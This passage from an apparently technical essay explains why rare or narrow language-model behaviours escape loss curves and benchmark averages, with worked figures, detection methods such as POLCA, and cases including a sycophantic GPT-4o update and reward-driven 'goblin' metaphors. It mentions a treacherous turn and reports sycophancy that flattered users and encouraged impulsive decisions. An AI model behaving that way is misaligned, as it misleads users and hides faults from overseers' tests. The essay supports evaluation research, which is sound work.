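A rare behaviour can also make a model's predictions worse. Suppose the training text describes the town neutrally, but the model warns about it anyway because it has learned to warn about several similar towns. If the warning adds 5 nats to the loss on one token in a million, it raises the average loss by 0.000005 nats. Gradient descent will push against the warning, but only weakly.

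In Kunstner and colleagues' simplest calculation, each class has its own adjustable number. With the step size of 10 from the earlier example, each step removes one part in 100,000 of the remaining error for a class that makes up a millionth of the data. About 24% of the original error would remain after 143,000 steps, the length of a Pythia training run. Adam would probably reduce the error faster.

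When a model makes a worse mistake, its loss can grow much more than the gradient that corrects it. With the usual language-model loss, the gradient on the correct token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) is the token's probability minus one. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.7%, the loss is about 5 nats and the gradient is −0.993. If the loss were four times as large, at 20 nats, the gradient would be almost exactly −1.

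An unwanted behaviour can also persist because it is part of a useful tendency. Suppose a general tendency to warn lowers the loss by 0.001 nats on 1% of tokens. This lowers the average by 0.00001 nats, twice as much as the mistaken warning raises it, so removing the whole tendency would make the average worse. The model could do better by learning an exception for the town, but a small model may have no spare capacity. Under the rule Huang and colleagues derived for their simplified networks, the model would learn the exception only if it lowered the average loss more than the least useful thing it would replace.

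This is an inference from their theory, since all the tasks they inserted lowered the loss when a model learned them. A direct test would insert, at a controlled rate, text that discourages an existing habit, then measure how long the habit survives. The aggregate loss would not be enough to judge the result, because it would change as little as it does for a useful behaviour, and learning elsewhere could offset a small increase from a harmful habit.

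### Behaviours on inputs absent from training

If the training text never mentions the town and never calls for a warning about it, the occurrence rate $p$ in training is zero, and so is the product $p\,\delta$, however large $\delta$ is. Measuring the training loss more precisely would then not help to show whether the model has the behaviour, as with the treacherous turn that Belrose and Pope discuss.

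A behaviour that occurs rarely in the wider population of text can be absent from the training text. If it matters for one token in ten trillion, a training set of a trillion tokens has only about a 10% chance of containing an example. Held-out text from the same source can also lack examples. A validation set of 838 million tokens, like the one Ajroldi and colleagues used, would have less than a one-in-10,000 chance of containing one.

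*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave an early general account of this problem. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. Factors such as the network's bias towards simple functions or its random starting weights then determine which of these models training produces.

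*PolyPythias* (van der Wal et al.), a more recent study of language models, found that models of the same size trained with different seeds usually had similar accuracy but often chose different answers. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, peaked at about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 steps, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there for the rest of training. These small models got many questions wrong, which left more room for disagreement than there would be between very accurate models.

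*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the full predictions of five runs at each model size during training. At first the runs became more alike, as they all learned how common each token was. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, when they began to use context, their predictions moved sharply apart. The larger models later became more alike again, but the smallest did not. The average loss fell throughout, including while the predictions were moving apart.

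The runs disagreed most on rare tokens. By the end of training, their predictions for these tokens were less alike than before training began. But loss on rare tokens also fell almost continuously, so even a separate loss curve for these tokens would not have shown that the runs disagreed.

Two models can have the same loss but behave differently, because the loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually comes next. Suppose both models give the correct token a probability of 50%, but one gives the rest to a harmless alternative and the other gives it to a dangerous one. Both have a loss of 0.69 nats on that token. When sampled, the first model produces the harmless alternative about half the time, and the second produces the dangerous one just as often. More examples of the same context would help distinguish the models only if other tokens sometimes followed it.

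The experiments by Fehlauer and colleagues are limited evidence about inputs absent from training, because the tokens they tested were rare, not absent. If runs disagree most where they have the least training data to learn from, we might expect at least as much disagreement where they have none, but this study didn't test that. It also used only 4,662 tokens of English validation text, and its largest models included one of the two faulty runs that van der Wal and colleagues identified, although the smaller sizes showed a similar pattern.

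## How many abrupt changes add up to a smooth loss curve, and how to separate them

A model can change abruptly while its average loss falls smoothly. Suppose a model learns 1,000 equally important skills, each in one jump and at a different time. Each jump accounts for a thousandth of the total fall in loss, so the plotted curve looks smooth. A model that improved slightly on all 1,000 skills at every step would have a similar curve. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) analyses this effect in a two-layer network and notes that the sum of abrupt learning curves is smooth only when there are many tasks.

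### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a theory of how a language model's loss falls. They assume that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills, such as recalling a particular fact or adding numbers. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most widely used skills first. The occurrence rate of the $k$-th skill is

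$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)} ,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ makes the rates add up to 1. Learning a skill lowers the loss from $b$ to $a$ on the tokens that use it, so by the dilution formula the average falls by $p_k(b-a)$. Once the model has learned $n$ skills, the loss it could still remove is

$$L_n - a = (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\, n^{-\alpha} .$$

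This is a power law, a smooth curve that appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

To relate this to the amount of data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a model needs a fixed number of examples of each skill, $\tau$, to learn it. The model then learns skill $k$ after about $\tau/p_k$ examples in total. After $D$ examples, the number of skills it has learned is proportional to $(D/\tau)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, and the remaining loss falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$.

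The table shows an example in which $\alpha$ is 1, each skill lowers the loss by 1 nat where the model uses it, and learning a skill takes 100 encounters.

| Skill | Fall in the average loss (nats) | Total examples needed | Removable loss left | Share of removable loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.608 | 164 | 0.392 | 61% |
| 2nd | 0.152 | 658 | 0.240 | 39% |
| 10th | 0.0061 | 16,400 | 0.058 | 9.5% |
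| 100th | 0.000061 | 1.6 million | 0.0060 | 1.0% |
| 780th | 0.000001 | 100 million | 0.00078 | 0.13% |

The first few jumps would be obvious on a loss curve, but the $k$th skill removes only about $\alpha/k$ of the loss that remains. The 780th skill occurs as often as the warning about the obscure town. The model learns this skill as abruptly as the first, but the loss barely falls.

For real text, the occurrence rates appear to fall much more slowly. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes and found that it fell as if $\alpha$ were 0.083. If this power law continued indefinitely, about 33,000 skills would be more common than one in a million, and rarer skills would together account for about 40% of all tokens. This extrapolates far beyond measurements of a few models, but it shows how skills that each have too little effect on the average loss to notice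 could together make up much of it.

### Tests on parity tasks and on text

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data that met its assumptions. Each input was a string of zeros and ones. The first 500 digits indicated which of 500 tasks to perform, and each task was to determine whether three particular digits among another 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. The tasks' frequencies followed the power law, with $\alpha$ set to 0.4.

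On each task, the network's loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped sharply. The drops came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly. The networks learned the tasks roughly from most to least common, and they learned more tasks when they were larger or had more data. The theory predicted that a task ten times rarer would take ten times as long to learn, but it took only about 6.5 times as long, so the average loss fell faster than expected during training.

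The experiment shows that abrupt learning can produce a smooth power law, but Michaud and colleagues had divided the data into separate tasks themselves, and ordinary text doesn't come divided this way. When they followed individual tokens across Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion weights, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but the loss on most improved at several sizes. They call the second kind polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on several genes, and suggest that predicting these tokens draws on several skills. They acknowledge that learning might instead be gradual and that, with only one training run at each size, some of the sharp drops could be noise. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

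They also looked for the skills directly. They calculated the gradient of the loss for each of 10,000 tokens and grouped tokens with similar gradients, assuming that the model predicts such tokens with the same internal mechanism. Many of the 400 groups made sense as skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence.

If the theory is right, the sizes of these groups should follow a power law with an exponent of about −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, and Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. When they applied the method to parity data with a known exponent of −1.4, they got about −1.1. Because the method can be off by that much, the result for text only weakly supports the theory.

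### When rare skills wait for common ones

The theory's learning times also depend on the optimiser. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, studied a simplified model with two skills, one rarer than the other. With stochastic gradient descent, the time needed to learn the rare skill was roughly inversely proportional to how often it occurred, as the quantization model assumes. With sign descent, the rare skill took at most about twice as long as the common one, however rare it was. Adam's results fell between those of the other two optimisers.

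Under sign descent, a common skill with a much larger gradient than a rare one determines the sign of almost every parameter update, so the model makes little progress on the rare skill until it has learned the common one. Liu and colleagues call this the Domino effect, and they also saw it when they trained a small network with Adam on two parity tasks.

In the idealised case that Kunstner and colleagues analysed, sign descent learned common and rare classes at the same rate. Whether it learns skills together or one after another depends on whether they share weights. Liu and colleagues split a loss into four parts of very different importance. Under sign descent, all four parts fell together when each had its own weight, but fell one after another when they shared weights.

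If a model learns its skills one after another at equal intervals, it takes 780 times as long to reach the 780th skill in the table as to reach the first. If learning time is inversely proportional to how often a skill occurs, it takes about 608,000 times as long. Either way, learning the 780th skill lowers the average loss by 0.000001 nats.

Published results for large language models don't clearly confirm the original timing either. In DeepMind's Chinchilla study, the loss fell with model size with an exponent of about 0.34. Given that figure, the quantization model predicts an exponent of 0.25 for data. The study estimated the data exponent at 0.28, but Liu and colleagues cite a later analysis of the same results that gives 0.37. Liu and colleagues don't claim that their simplest model fully describes how the loss falls.

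*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) gives a condition for learning in clear stages. The model must finish learning one skill before it starts learning the next. Otherwise, several skills improve at once and their drops in loss merge.

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the quantization model usually treats skills as independent and additive, ignoring how some skills build on others. It also points out that the groups researchers discover often don't correspond to skills that people can interpret. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses the quantization model to explain why the benefit of a larger language model depends on the amount of unique text available, because repeating the same text adds no new rare skills.

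### Induction heads and the bump in the loss

Some abrupt changes are large enough to see in the average loss. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies the best-known example, the formation of induction heads. An attention head is a part of a transformer that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If a text has already mentioned "Elm Street", the head makes "Street" more likely the next time "Elm" appears.

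"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports that induction heads formed during a short period early in training in every model studied with more than one layer. The training loss had a visible bump during this period. The models also became much better at using earlier text, measured by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. When the researchers altered the architecture to change when the heads could form, the timing of this improvement changed too. Removing the heads from small models also removed much of this ability. For large models, the evidence that the heads account for most of it is mainly correlational.

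The change is visible because repetition is common in text. For example, if induction heads lowered the loss by 1 nat on 10% of tokens, the average would fall by 0.1 nats, or 20,000 times the effect of the warning. An induction head also works with any tokens, including rare ones, so it could help a model complete the obscure town's name the second time a passage mentions it, even though the model has seldom seen the name before. We can tell from the bump that the model has gained a broad skill, but we can't learn anything from it about particular rare cases in which the model uses that skill.

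### Features that form while the loss is flat

A model can also make progress that does not yet affect its loss on any example. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition and finding the shortest path through a network. For six of the tasks, as the training budget grew, the loss changed little over a wide range and then fell rapidly. They found similar drops within individual training runs.

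To see what the models learned before the drop, Naidu and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular piece of information from a network's internal signals. Before the loss fell, the probes could detect the digit carried from one column to the next in early columns. The team calls this kind of information a quiet feature.

They then tested whether the models relied on the carry information. In models that had mastered 32-digit binary addition, removing it raised the loss from about 0.0000000001 to 0.03, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. In 16-digit addition, however, the probes could also read the next input digit, and removing that feature made no difference. A probe can therefore detect information that a model doesn't need for its answer, so the removal test is much stronger evidence that a model uses a feature than the probe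 alone.

Each model had only one task, so averaging over many skills cannot explain these flat losses. Reporting the loss by task would not have revealed the feature. The team had to know how addition works to decide what to look for.

### Separating the loss by example and by direction

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra developed Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), a method for finding abrupt changes without choosing the skill in advance. It follows the loss on each example instead of the average, and divides each example's change in loss among different directions in which the weights moved.

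A direction here is a fixed combination of changes to all the weights. The team saves checkpoints during training and, at regular intervals, finds the direction in which the slope of the average loss changes most sharply. Each new direction must be at right angles to those already chosen. Some of these directions mainly capture weights swinging back and forth, so the team discards any along which the average loss rises over training as a whole.

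Next, they estimate how much of each example's change in loss came from movement along each direction. If the weights move a distance $m$ along direction $b$ between two checkpoints, the change in the loss on example $x$ due to that movement is approximately

$$\Delta L_b(x) \approx g_b(x)\,m + \tfrac{1}{2}\,h_b(x)\,m^2 ,$$

where $g_b(x)$ is the slope of that example's loss along $b$ and $h_b(x)$ is its curvature. Suppose an example's loss has a slope of 2 along one direction and −2 along another, and the weights move by −0.1 along both. Ignoring curvature, the first movement lowers the loss by 0.2 and the second raises it by 0.2. The example's total loss stays the same even though both parts have changed.

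Adding up these changes gives a curve for each example and direction. For each direction, the team removes examples whose curves rise over training and groups the rest by curve shape. Examples that improve at the same time along the same direction probably depend on the same skill. One example can belong to different groups in different directions, which addresses the problem of polygenic tokens.

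### Carrying digits in addition

The team first tested POLCA on a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. They tracked 5,000 digits of its answers along 50 directions. Two skills were known in advance: calculating the digit in each position and carrying a 1 from the previous position. For carrying, they measured each group's purity, the share of its digits that required a carry.

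A group counted as having a hidden breakthrough if its curves accelerated most, on average, after step 1,000, by which time the average loss had levelled off.

| Curves used for grouping | Highest purity for carrying | Groups with hidden breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Each example's total loss | 0.514 | 0% |
| Loss changes assigned to individual weights | 0.792 | 1.9% |
| Loss changes along random directions | 0.902 | 3.1% |
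| POLCA | 0.973 | 35.5% |

Grouping by total loss separated the digit positions but not the carries. If the digits are random, a carry reaches the tens position in 45% of sums and the hundreds position in 49.5%, so a purity of 0.514 is close to chance. The purest POLCA group consisted almost entirely of carries and contained 74% of the relevant carries that POLCA had assigned to any group.

The comparison favours the methods that use many directions, because they produce many more groups from which to pick the purest. Random directions also reached a purity of 0.902, so much of the improvement may come from dividing up the loss, whichever directions are used. The hidden breakthroughs depended much more on the choice of directions, falling from 35.5% to 3.1% of groups when the directions were random. That count includes small changes as well as large ones, because the test measures when a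 curve accelerates most, not how far it falls.

Carrying is a common skill in this task, but its improvement was not visible in the average loss because it overlapped with other improvements. A loss curve can therefore obscure common behaviours as well as rare ones. Even the total loss on individual examples was not enough to separate the improvement in carrying from the others.

### Grammar in a Wikipedia model

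The second test used a model with 40 million weights, trained on about 115 million tokens from Wikipedia. The team tracked the loss on 12,600 tokens along 30 directions and kept the 26 along which the average loss fell. For 22 of these, they could describe at least one group of tokens in simple grammatical terms. One group was "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss changed in opposite ways for noun phrases that rename the noun before them and for similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list.

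Many of these groups changed suddenly along one direction while the total loss on the same tokens fell smoothly. Grouping by total loss revealed breakthroughs only very early in training. Nobody knows the correct list of skills for Wikipedia text, so Kangaslahti and colleagues could not measure purity as they had for addition. They labelled the groups automatically by parts of speech, then refined these labels by reading the ten most typical examples in each group. They note that this labelling misses many skills people could recognise.

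They also say that they tested only small models. Finding the directions takes a lot of computation for large models, and the method needs frequent checkpoints to show when a change happened. A direction may also combine several skills. They suggest that directions requiring less computation could work for larger models, since these produced groups that were only slightly less pure. However, the random directions, which required the least computation of those they tried, missed most of the hidden breakthroughs.

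### Changes in representation geometry

Other researchers track how a model's internal signals change, without dividing up the loss. Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, took the final layer's list of numbers for the last token of each of 15,000 text sequences. They measured how evenly these lists varied across different dimensions. If $p_i$ is the share of the variation in dimension $i$, the effective number of dimensions is

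$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr) .$$

Four dimensions with equal shares of the variation give a value of 4. If one dimension has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the value is 1.18.

In the OLMo and Pythia models studied, this number fell sharply while the step size was increasing, then grew two- to threefold, then shrank again. The loss fell almost continuously through all three phases. As the number grew, the models' predictions increasingly matched the statistics of short phrases in the training text. In the Pythia models, accuracy on factual questions rose suddenly around the time this match stopped improving, and most of the gain came in the final phase. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove that the change in geometry caused the gain.

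A change in how a model solves a problem can also have a very small effect on the loss. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe a theory of Bayesian inference in which a simple, less accurate solution can at first be preferable to a complex, accurate one. With $n$ examples, the complex solution becomes preferable at roughly

$$n\,\Delta\ell = \Delta\lambda \ln n ,$$

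where $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in average loss and $\Delta\lambda$ the difference in complexity. If $\Delta\lambda$ is 10 and the switch happens at a million examples, the loss changes by only 0.00014 nats. A later switch would change it even less. Gradient descent doesn't carry out Bayesian inference exactly, so this shows how such a change could be hard to see, not that language models undergo it.

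*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports a transition that does not show up in loss curves. This is a much stronger claim and needs caution. Across eight Pythia models, scores on HellaSwag (a reasoning test) and TruthfulQA (a truthfulness test) had a correlation of −0.989. According to Amin, the two abilities compete in models below about 3.5 billion weights and improve together above that size.

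The correlation is calculated across finished models of different sizes, so it is not evidence of an abrupt change during training. Any two scores that move steadily in opposite directions as models grow will have a correlation near −1, even if neither affects the other. The uncertainty range for the threshold is 2.9 to 13.4 billion weights, which extends beyond the largest Pythia model, at 12 billion. Dividing both scores by the model's width changes the correlation to +0.963, but Amin acknowledges that dividing by a shared, growing number can create a spurious positive correlation. The preprint also reports similar patterns in other model families, but those results also rely largely on comparing benchmark averages.

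### Could these methods find the warning about the town?

At one token in a million, the warning is unlikely to appear at all in the samples that these methods take from ordinary text.

| Method | Sample | Expected number of warning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues' comparison of losses on individual tokens | 10,000 tokens | 0.01 |
| Michaud and colleagues' grouping by gradient | 10,000 tokens | 0.01 |
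| POLCA on Wikipedia | 12,600 tokens | 0.013 |
| Li, Agrawal and colleagues' measure of geometry | 15,000 final tokens | 0.015 |

Each sample has only about a 1% to 1.5% chance of containing even one relevant token, and for the Wikipedia model, POLCA required at least 300 tokens in a group, or 2.4% of the sample. A random sample would need about 300 million tokens to contain 300 that call for the warning, more than twice as many as the model saw in training. The directions are another obstacle, because the team chose them from the curvature of the average loss, to which a behaviour this rare contributes almost nothing.

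Grouping by gradient also becomes impractical, because it compares every token with every other. Finding ten examples of the warning in a random sample of 10 million tokens would take a million times as many comparisons as Michaud and colleagues made. They also kept only tokens that the model predicted confidently, which would exclude the warning if the model produced it only occasionally.

The geometry measure has the same weakness as the average loss. If the warning had its own dimension but contributed only a millionth of the variation, it would raise the effective number of dimensions by at most about 0.0015%. Probes can detect much rarer features, but only if a tester knows what to look for and has enough examples.

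A tester who suspected that the model treated this town differently could add 300 passages about it to the sample. POLCA might then show when the model learned the warning and which direction in the weights it depended on. Without that suspicion, the methods could at best find the warning as part of a more common behaviour. If the model uses the same mechanism to warn about many dangerous places, the tokens in those warnings might form a group large enough to notice, but the tester would still have to ask about this town to learn that the model warns people away from it.

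## What benchmark averages miss

Benchmarks test the answers of a finished model, so the score doesn't depend on whether the model learned a behaviour early or late. But a benchmark average can miss a rare behaviour. The test may have too few queries to produce it even once, or the behaviour may appear in so few of the test's thousands of items that it barely changes the average. A test can also miss a common behaviour if nobody designed it to measure that behaviour.

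### The chance of meeting a rare behaviour

Suppose testers draw $n$ queries at random from those that users send, and each query has a probability $p$ of producing a certain behaviour. The chance that at least one of them produces it is

$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

One user query in 100,000 is about the obscure town. If the model gives the warning every time, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of producing a warning, while ten million queries from users would produce about 100. Testers would need about 300,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one warning, or about 3 million if the model gave it only one time in ten.

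We can use the same formula to interpret a clean test result. If a behaviour has probability $p$, the chance that it never appears in $n$ queries is about $e^{-pn}$, which falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. Zero occurrences in $n$ queries therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about $3/n$, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 clean queries, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which is 300 times the rate of the warning. At that rate, the behaviour would occur 30,000 times in ten million queries.

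| Test queries | Expected warnings | Chance of at least one | Highest rate still plausible if none appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 164 (size of HumanEval) | 0.0016 | 0.16% | 1 in 55 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 1 in 330 |
| 14,000 (size of MMLU) | 0.14 | 13% | 1 in 4,700 |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 million | 100 | almost 100% | 1 in 3.3 million |

These figures apply to random samples of user queries. HumanEval contains only programming problems and MMLU only academic questions, so the chance that either produces the warning is close to zero. A clean result on either benchmark puts an upper limit on how often the warning appears for similar queries, but provides little evidence about the other queries users send.

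A clean result is also weaker evidence when the test questions are related. MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, has 2,500 questions, but these are 250 problems, each in ten languages. If a fault depends on the problem and not on the language, it has only 250 separate chances to appear. The fault's highest plausible rate after a clean result is then about 1 in 83 instead of 1 in 830.

### A rare fault and the noise in a score

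Even when a test does include the fault, the average may not show it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats benchmark questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. If each answer is right or wrong and a share $s$ of $n$ answers is right, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}} .$$

If a model gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, the standard error of its score is about 1.3 percentage points. A fault that makes the model get wrong 0.1% of the questions, which it would otherwise answer correctly, affects one question and lowers the score by 0.1 points, less than a tenth of the standard error. The test would need about 640,000 questions for a 0.1-point shift to reach two standard errors, even if we knew exactly what the score would have been without the fault.

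When questions come in related groups, this formula underestimates the error. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller allowed for this grouping in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Differences much larger than 0.1 points can therefore be noise. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing test results, re-analyses a public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking are not statistically significant.

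Asking the same questions repeatedly helps only up to a point. Some of the variation in a score comes from randomness in the model's answers, and the rest from which questions are in the test. In Miller's example, where question difficulty ranges evenly from impossible to trivial, unlimited repetition removes two-thirds of the variance. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions. Repetition can therefore uncover a fault with a low elicitation probability on a question in the test, but not a fault that appears only on questions the test leaves out.

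As with the loss, testers can remove some of the noise by comparing two versions of a model on the same items. If the versions differed only in the fault, exactly one answer out of 1,000 would change, and anyone reading the list of changes would see it, but real updates change far more answers.

### Answers that change in both directions

Studies of compressed models show that a model's behaviour can change a lot while its average score stays about the same. Developers compress a model to make it cheaper to run, by storing its weights less precisely (quantization) or by setting many of them to zero (pruning). They often defend the compressed model by showing that its benchmark score is close to the original's.

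Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared two quantized versions of the same model on 1,000 school mathematics problems. They scored 74.28% and 73.70%, a difference of 0.58 points. But the first version alone solved 9.1% of the problems, and the second alone solved 8.5%, so the versions differed on about 177 problems. Nearly all of these differences cancelled out in the average. Singh uses this case as an illustration because it is easy to read, and notes that it is the most extreme of the eight in the experiment.

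The pattern is common, though. Singh also collected 1,707 published comparisons with results for each item. The share of items that changed between right and wrong was typically about five times the change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of these they got different items right. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Dutta and colleagues that quantization changed 5% to 13.6% of answers between right and wrong while accuracy fell by less than 2%.

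Churn also determines how many items a test needs. Suppose a developer wants to show that two models' accuracies differ by less than a margin $m$, and that a share $p_d$ of items changes between right and wrong. With the usual 5% error rate, and an 80% chance of success if the models are in fact equally accurate, the number of items required is

$$n = \left(\frac{2.49\,\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2 .$$

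At the median churn of 12%, a margin of 2 points requires 1,855 items. A margin of 0.1 points, small enough to rule out a fault on 0.1% of items, would require about 740,000. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None came with a margin stated in advance, or with item-by-item results for the tasks it relied on.

Churn doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become worse or acquired a new behaviour. Many of the changes are on questions where the model's top answers were nearly tied, so a slight disturbance can change which one it gives. These changes make it harder to find a rare fault by comparing answers item by item. If 177 answers change for ordinary reasons, one more that changes because of the fault won't stand out unless the tester knows what to look for.

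### Subgroups under a stable average

Faults are easier to find when they affect a recognisable group, but an average score doesn't show whether they do. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) gave an early account of this problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Hidden stratification means that a dataset contains important subgroups that its labels don't distinguish. For example, a "lung cancer" label covers several kinds of tumour that look different on a scan.

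Their clearest example is a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. They measured the chance that the model would rank a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The overall score was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and only 0.77 for those without one. A chest drain treats a collapsed lung, and 80% of the cases in the test set had one. The overall score therefore mostly reflected patients already treated, while the model did worse on untreated patients, whose lives could be in danger.

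In a second dataset, a model detected 98.1% of the 643 hip fractures but only 90% of the 38 subtle ones. If it had missed every subtle fracture, its overall detection rate would still have been about 93%.

Pruning an image classifier also changes its accuracy unevenly across classes. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks at each level of pruning on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and checked which classes gained or lost accuracy relative to the overall change.

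| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.68% | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 |

The test has a 5% false-alarm rate, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would pass it by chance. The 68 classes that passed at 30% pruning are therefore weak evidence, but the 170 that passed at 50% are far more than chance would produce, and overall accuracy had fallen by only 0.8 points. Losses were also more concentrated than gains, and the average losing class fell much further than the average gaining class rose.

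Some of these losses may matter less than they seem. Hooker and colleagues asked people to examine images on which pruned and unpruned networks usually disagreed. About 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images, and 59% showed more than one object. Many of these images had no single right answer, so a different answer from the pruned network was not necessarily a mistake.

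Language models show similar differences between subgroups. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half of the 8 billion weights in Qwen3-8B and asked it questions in several languages. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points in English and by 21.3 points in Swahili. On a benchmark with 99% English and 1% Swahili questions, the average would fall by 1.3 points, only 0.2 more than if all the questions were in English.

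*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) tested 50 quantized models for social bias. On two multiple-choice tests, 13% to 14% of responses changed even where the overall bias score did not change significantly. On a test of longer conversations the figure was 21%, but those responses were judged by another model, which overcounted changes on some similar tests.

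The shifts for particular groups were larger than the average. Across all the models, biased responses about short people fell by 1.1% and those about men rose by 1.6%. In the quantized versions of one model with 14 billion weights, the fall was 10.3% and the rise was 7%. The paper's abstract gives larger extremes, an improvement of 14.1% and a deterioration of 18.6%, but these come from two different models, so they don't show how much the shifts can differ between groups within one model.

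However, a stable average doesn't always hide an uneven effect. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that quantization had similar effects across the subgroups it compared, both on the probability of a "yes" answer and on toxic language. But the differences between subgroups grew in the text the models generated, so the result depended on what the researchers measured.

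### Behaviours that the test does not measure

A larger or more finely divided test will not reveal a behaviour that its scoring ignores. If a benchmark asks for the population of the obscure town and scores only the number, a model that answers correctly and adds a warning never to go there will get full marks.

The format of the questions can have the same effect. Wen and colleagues gave their pruned model the same questions twice, once with four answers to choose from and once without. The original model correctly dated the discovery of the Azores to about 1427. The pruned model answered "the 15th century", but still picked the right date from a list. Among Swahili questions that the original model had answered correctly in both formats, the pruned model could still recognise but no longer produce the answer to 39%, compared with 12% in English. A multiple-choice benchmark would count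 all of these as correct, although users normally ask questions without supplying the answer.

The best-documented case from a released model is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its responses were aimed too much at pleasing users. It flattered them, but also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had recognised the problem from early use and feedback by 27 April, and began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

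The update had passed OpenAI's automated tests, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and had done well in a trial with a small number of users. But none of the tests the company ran before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the trial users seemed to like it.

The tests missed this behaviour because none of them measured it. The behaviour was broad, so a small test would have detected it, and neither sample size nor dilution explains the miss. For example, if the share of flattering answers to requests for personal advice had risen from 10% to 30%, then with 100 such requests to each version, the rise would be more than three times the standard error of the difference.

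A larger user trial would probably not have helped. The trial measured approval through ratings, preferences and patterns of use, and OpenAI notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI also suspects that a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the problem. The trial therefore partly measured the same approval that training had rewarded, and adding participants would only have made that measurement more precise.

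The goblin metaphors that spread through OpenAI's later models are closer to a narrow trait. A creature in a metaphor doesn't make an answer wrong, so accuracy tests wouldn't penalise it. OpenAI first measured the habit after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was overfamiliar. While the company was checking for verbal tics, a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

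Counting the word "goblin" across all responses was enough to show that its use had nearly tripled, which the standard tests had missed. OpenAI later found the reward that had caused the increase by dividing the traffic by personality. The "Nerdy" personality had the most mentions, but during training they rose by nearly the same proportion with or without that personality's instructions. GPT-5.5, which never offered the personality, used such words more than its predecessor did.

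Two cases at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, involve faults in the surrounding software rather than behaviours a model had learned. They are still useful because the company reports how much traffic each fault affected and which tests missed it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes one fault that sent some requests to servers with the wrong configuration. It affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. If those requests were, say, 10 points less accurate, average accuracy would have fallen by 0.08 points at first and 1.6 points in the worst hour. Even the larger drop is close to the standard error of a 1,000-item test.

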